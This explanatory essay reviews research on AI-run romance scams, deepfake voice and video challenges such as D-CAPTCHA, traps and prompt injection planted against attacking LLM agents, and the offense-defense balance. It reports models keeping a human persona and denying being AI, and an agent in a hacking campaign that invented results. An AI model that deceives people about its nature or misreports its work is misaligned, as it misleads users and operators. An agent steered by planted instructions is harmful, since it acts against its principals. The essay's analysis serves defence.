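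Mirsky told Greenberg that this handover "completely bypasses any vendor safeguards". Anthropic replied that the study used a model it no longer offers, and that its newer Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance scams. The researchers answered that the 97% probably refers to whole scams, including the request for money, and not to the friendly part they had automated. That seems a fair objection, though a test of three moderation tools can't support Mirsky's claim about "any" safeguards.

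Disclosure was the other safeguard. The researchers told three leading models to keep up a human persona and then asked them, 100 times in all, whether they were AIs. None admitted it. When the researchers repeated the test on newer models in 2026, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 admitted it if the questioner said that such deception was unethical and demanded an admission. When simply asked whether they were bots, ChatGPT admitted it less than half the time and Claude never did. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro kept up its human persona throughout.

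### Is a model cheaper than a captive?

The study also contains the best evidence against the idea that AI makes these scams cheaper. Insiders told the researchers that cost was the main obstacle to automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model. Mirsky accepts this. "It may be that they don't yet feel forced to automate," he told Greenberg, and pointed out that syndicates also collect ransoms for the people they hold.

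But the insiders were describing prices in late 2024 and 2025. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If friendly chat followed the same curve, a conversation that cost a dollar in early 2025 would cost about a cent by the end of 2026. Epoch's estimate is based on tests such as science questions, not on friendly chat. Still, the agent in the study did well enough with a model from early 2025, so a scammer can benefit from falling prices without needing better models.

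To illustrate the ransom's effect with invented numbers, suppose a captive costs $400 a month to feed, house and guard, and keeps up 20 conversations, or $20 for each. If his family pays $3,000 for his release after a year, that offsets $250 a month and lowers the net cost to $7.50 per conversation. A model that costs $30 per conversation is more expensive in both cases. If its price fell at Epoch's rate, it would drop below $20 in about two months and below $7.50 in six or seven. But with a ransom of $4,800, the captive would cost the syndicate nothing overall, and no model could be cheaper.

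In December 2026, *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) directly compared the cost of AI romance scams, run in a simulated online environment, with that of human labour in scam centres. The safeguards of the most advanced models held, and very small models were not capable enough. Medium-sized open models, which anyone can download and run, could carry out the scams and cut the cost by more than 90%. This is strong evidence that the insiders' answer is out of date, at least where a syndicate bears the full cost of its workers. It also makes commercial safeguards less decisive, because no vendor monitors a gang that runs its own copy of a model.

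Even when AI makes conversation cheap, limits remain on the number of victims a scam can handle. *I Do Intend to Deliver (2026)*, a study of AI-run marketplace scams, notes that the scammer still pays for tokens in every conversation, including those with people who never send money. The scheme therefore needs very cheap tokens, well-chosen targets or large payoffs. Romance-baiting offers large payoffs, with losses that often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it also relies on senior closers. In the Myanmar division, about 40 people did all the work other than chatting. Even if a model took over all the chat and the other 260 workers retrained to do that work, the division could handle only seven or eight times as many victims.

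Criminals have begun to automate more of the work of running scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a "semi-automated" scam from Cambodia, in which a fake dating agency used both staff with ChatGPT and an automated chatbot to target young men in Indonesia. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) says the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. Graphika, a firm that investigates online deception, saw little generative AI in romance scams for its 2025 report but has seen more since, according to its *Fauxmantic Overtures*.

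The insiders' evidence on cost also comes from syndicates that already have a captive workforce. A newcomer without one would have to compare the price of a model with the price of building a compound. Erin West, a former California prosecutor who runs an anti-scam organisation, told Greenberg that scammers could now work from "somebody's two-bedroom apartment", where the police would have much more trouble finding them. Some scammers already use invented people on a large scale. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that the network used more than 4,700 AI personas, which dealt with 25,000 people.

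## Whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage

Mirsky thinks defenders can win by exploiting weaknesses in the attacker's own AI, but he expects them to lose if they only repair weaknesses after each attack. On its website, the Offensive AI Research Lab writes that "we are grossly unprepared" for offensive AI. It supports this by citing a 2021 warning from the US National Security Commission on AI, which was about the American government.

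The fullest version of the argument comes from Mirsky (2022), in *DF-Captcha*, a draft he wrote alone. It has three premises:

- Deepfake generators keep improving, so the flaws that passive detectors look for will disappear.
- Every generator has limits, and a defender can force it to reveal them.
- A defender can add a new test more easily than an attacker can build a better generator.

Mirsky concluded that this puts the defender "one step ahead of the attacker". He based the draft on a provisional patent submitted that January, so he may have had a financial interest in the idea.

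### Is passive detection a losing game?

In 2023 Mirsky called passive detection "potentially a losing game", and in 2024 "increasingly a losing battle". Detectors have lost one useful clue, the pulse. A real face changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, so a face without a pulse used to look suspicious. Popular Science's *Scientists warn deepfakes are about to become undetectable* describes a team that made 32 deepfake videos and expected its detector to flag them for lacking a pulse, but the detector picked up heartbeats and classed the people as real. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, agrees with Mirsky, writing in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate" (Lyu, 2026).

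Still, passive detection has not failed yet. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on live video from two face-swap programs that were not in its training data. When the person on camera held still, the detector's AUC was 0.878, meaning it had an 87.8% chance of rating a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video. Guessing would score 0.5. The result is too low for screening every caller but high enough to be useful. Mirsky's alternative also depends on passive detection, because something has to judge how the caller responds to a challenge.

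### How D-CAPTCHA tests a caller

Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023) built D-CAPTCHA, a CAPTCHA for phone calls, in *Deepfake CAPTCHA*. Mirsky is the last of the paper's four authors. Websites use ordinary CAPTCHAs to tell people from bots, usually by asking them to recognise something. D-CAPTCHA asks the caller to make a sound, such as a hum, a laugh or a few sung notes, because a voice cloner trained on normal speech is likely to distort it.

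The system first records the caller stating a name. It then picks a random task, and a random version of that task (a particular tune to hum, for instance), and plays the instructions. The caller must pass four checks:

- **Time:** the response has to start within about a second, which rules out slower and better software.
- **Realism:** a deepfake detector looks for distortion.
- **Task:** a classifier confirms that the caller did what the system asked.
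- **Identity:** a speaker-recognition model compares the response with the earlier recording.

Without the identity check, an impostor could switch off the clone and hum in his own voice. He can still switch off the clone when the task is to clap or whistle, because those sounds carry too little of the speaker's voice to compare. The identity model also performed poorly on humming and coughing.

Yasur and colleagues tested the system on 3,317 genuine responses from 20 volunteers and 8,758 cloned ones. They set the realism, task and identity checks so that each would wrongly reject about 1% of genuine responses. The system caught 89% to 100% of the fakes, depending on the task, and its overall accuracy was 91% to 100%. The best passive detector, working on ordinary speech, caught 66% of fakes and was 71% accurate.

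Much of the gain probably came from the task and identity checks, and not only from the challenges making fakes sound worse. The same passive detector scored lower on every type of challenge than on ordinary speech. Another detector's score rose from 0.949 to 0.978 when callers talked while clapping, but fell to 0.833 when they coughed. All the fakes came from a single voice cloner.

The researchers had chosen that cloner after asking 41 volunteers to rate 90 clips from five programs and from real people. They wrote in the abstract that most volunteers could not tell real from fake, but the results are more mixed. A fake counted as successful if a volunteer rated it no more than one standard deviation below their average for genuine clips, and even by this lenient standard the best cloner succeeded only 46% of the time. The clones did better in a second test, in which volunteers judged whether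 the voice sounded like the right person. The volunteers also knew some clips were fake, and a frightened parent would probably listen less critically.

Yasur and colleagues proposed using D-CAPTCHA in the waiting rooms of confidential online meetings and in a phone app that vets calls to bankers, technicians and elderly people. They recommended challenging only some callers, such as those not in the user's address book. That seems sensible, because the system wrongly rejected up to 2.3% of genuine responses. A call centre that challenged 10,000 honest callers a day could turn away up to 230.

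### How well the challenges have lasted

Within about a year, a newer voice cloner had beaten six of D-CAPTCHA's nine challenges, including changes of accent, speed and volume. Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) reported this in *PITCH*, for which they recorded 100 people attempting 20 challenges and turned the recordings into 1.6 million fakes. But ten of the 20 challenges still worked, among them whispering, speaking through cupped hands and talking over music. Using those ten raised the automated system's AUC from 0.56 for ordinary speech to 0.887.

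On a harder set of clips, people judging alone were right 72.6% of the time and the automated system 87.7%. When Mittal and colleagues replaced people's answers with the system's wherever its confidence was higher, accuracy reached 84.5%, still below the system alone. They did not test commercial voice cloners such as ElevenLabs.

Singing looks less secure as a challenge too. In 2022 Mirsky argued that deep learning "does not multitask well" and that a generator could not, for example, produce a victim's singing voice without recordings of it. *OneVoice* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that converts ordinary speech, emotional speech and singing at least as well as specialised models. A fast version processes ten seconds of audio in about three seconds on a data-centre chip. The researchers did not test the model against D-CAPTCHA. The time check is also easier to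 meet, since *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) reports a delay of less than a tenth of a second for the fastest live voice converter.

An attacker can also add inaudible noise that misleads the automated checks. In *D-CAPTCHA++*, Nguyen-Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) rebuilt parts of the system and found that such attacks beat the deepfake detector about a third of the time. After they retrained the detector on similar examples, the attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time.

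The best recent evidence for challenges comes from video. When Firc and colleagues asked people to turn their heads, smile or cover part of their faces, the detector's AUC rose from 0.878 to 0.988 across 108 live sessions. The complete system missed two of 72 attacks and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions. The study had only six participants, so these figures could change a good deal with a larger group.

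Covering the face, which Mirsky had recommended in 2022, made one of the two face-swap programs harder to detect than when the person held still (0.840 against 0.910). The researchers had turned on a setting that keeps a hand visible in front of the swapped face. Popular advice such as the "three-finger test" relies on a similar gesture, in which the other person holds three fingers in front of their face. IBTimes UK's *What Is The Three-Finger Test?* reports that the test exposed a scammer during a live call. Failing the test is good evidence of a fake, but a scammer with better software may pass it.

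A challenge is weaker still if the system checks only whether the person performed the movement. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, had an operator follow the on-screen instructions for Google's selfie-video sign-in while using a synthetic face. Google's system accepted the face and registered it for the test account.

These results support Mirsky's second premise for now, since researchers keep finding tasks that current generators do badly. His third premise is weaker. He compares the cost of adding a challenge with the cost of developing a better generator, but fraudsters rarely have to develop one. Companies and universities improve voice conversion for legitimate uses such as entertainment, and fraudsters only have to download the result. Defenders have to retest their challenges against each new program and persuade honest callers to whisper or sing.

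### Traps for attacking agents

Mirsky applies the same strategy to LLM agents that break into computer networks. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents defences against agents built for penetration testing, or attacking a network with permission to find its weaknesses. A criminal could use the same kind of agent without permission.

An agent decides what to do next by reading what the network sends back, so a defender can influence the agent by planting text for it to read. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues exploit models' biases, limited memory and faults in splitting text into tokens. Their "cloak" steers the agent away from valuable systems. The "honey" consists of honeytokens, fake items such as passwords that reveal an intruder who uses them. The "trap" draws the agent into a loop that wastes its time. The framework also includes counterattacks, which are legally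 riskier because a company that damages an intruder's computer may be breaking the law.

Another team built a similar system, Mantis, which combines decoys with prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions that a model follows as if they came from its user (*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, 2024). According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions, and attacking agents can learn to recognise and skip decoys. The weaknesses that Mirsky's team used may not last either. Poor memory also frustrates paying customers, so AI companies have a strong reason to fix it.

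*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security firm Horizon3.ai, concludes that deception still works on AI agents, but for different reasons than on people. It draws on a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton that compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human security testers.

A small experiment shows what deception adds to ordinary repairs. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, first placed decoys next to a real leak of a secret key. In both sessions with decoys, the agent ignored them, took the real key and copied the protected records. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a smaller model under three conditions:

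| Condition | Records stolen | Attacker detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leak left open | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced with a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All of the prevention came from closing the leak, and the fake key added detection. This result counts against treating patching as second best. But the experiment favours patching, because the network had one weakness and the defender knew where it was. A real company has weaknesses it doesn't know about, and an alarm is most useful for those. Ghifiardi also used only small models, and told the agent in the 60 sessions where to look.

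In a separate trial, the traps also caught a legitimate AI agent. It already had the correct key, but it picked up the fake one, used it and lost its access. Honeytokens traditionally work because legitimate users have no reason to touch them, and that assumption becomes less safe as companies give routine work to agents.

In a Stanford talk in February 2026, Mirsky stressed that these methods help both sides. He said that attackers and defenders were both moving from simple scripts to autonomous LLM agents. He presented a defence that plants traps for intruding agents, then called such attacks a "double-edged sword". He next described a blind spot that he said affects all coding agents and reasoning models. An attacker can use it to mislead the AI that a company relies on to review code or examine suspected malware. He was more cautious in the talk than in 2022, when he expected the generator's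 limits to favour the defender.

### Attacks without human supervision

The 2021 survey's judgement that AI could not yet attack without human supervision was reasonable for the tools of the time but did not hold for long. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People still supervised it lightly, choosing the targets and approving the most important steps, and the model sometimes invented results.

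In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Defenders need to find flaws to fix them, but have much less use for a working attack.

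### Who gains when both sides automate

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the balance is shifting towards attackers. In *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, Song (2025) argues that an attacker needs one working flaw, while a defender has to patch them all. She also says that leading models can find previously unknown flaws for "a few dollars", and that hospitals take an average of 471 days to deploy fixes.

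Others think the balance depends on how much each side invests. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled attacks on software flaws and found that more investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side has the same chance of finding any one of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attacker needs just one that remains. If the chance of finding each flaw is p, the attacker succeeds with probability

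1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰

When p is 1%, the attacker succeeds about 9% of the time, because he rarely finds anything. At 50%, he succeeds 94% of the time. At 99%, his success rate falls back to about 9%, because the defender has already fixed nearly everything the attacker finds. Cheap AI searches could therefore help attackers for some years and then help defenders.

But this assumes that users install the fixes. If only half the fixes are in place when the attack comes, the attacker's chance at p = 99% is above 99%. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model of the same class as Mythos Preview for general use, with safeguards, about two months after giving selected organisations early access. Two months is useful to a software company that can update its product overnight, but does little for a hospital that needs more than a year to update its systems.

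Impersonation does not follow this model, because nobody can list and repair every way to deceive a person, but defenders can still check a caller's identity. Other experts in the 2023 Los Angeles Times article that quoted Mirsky recommended a family code word, and Mittal and colleagues note that calling back or asking a personal question often exposes a caller using a relative's cloned voice. These precautions rely on something the impostor lacks rather than on flaws in the fake, so a better generator does not weaken them. They are harder to use in a call centre that handles thousands of strangers a day, where a system like D-CAPTCHA is more useful. At Arup, requiring staff to phone the finance chief on a known number before any large transfer would probably have stopped the fraud, however convincing the video call was.
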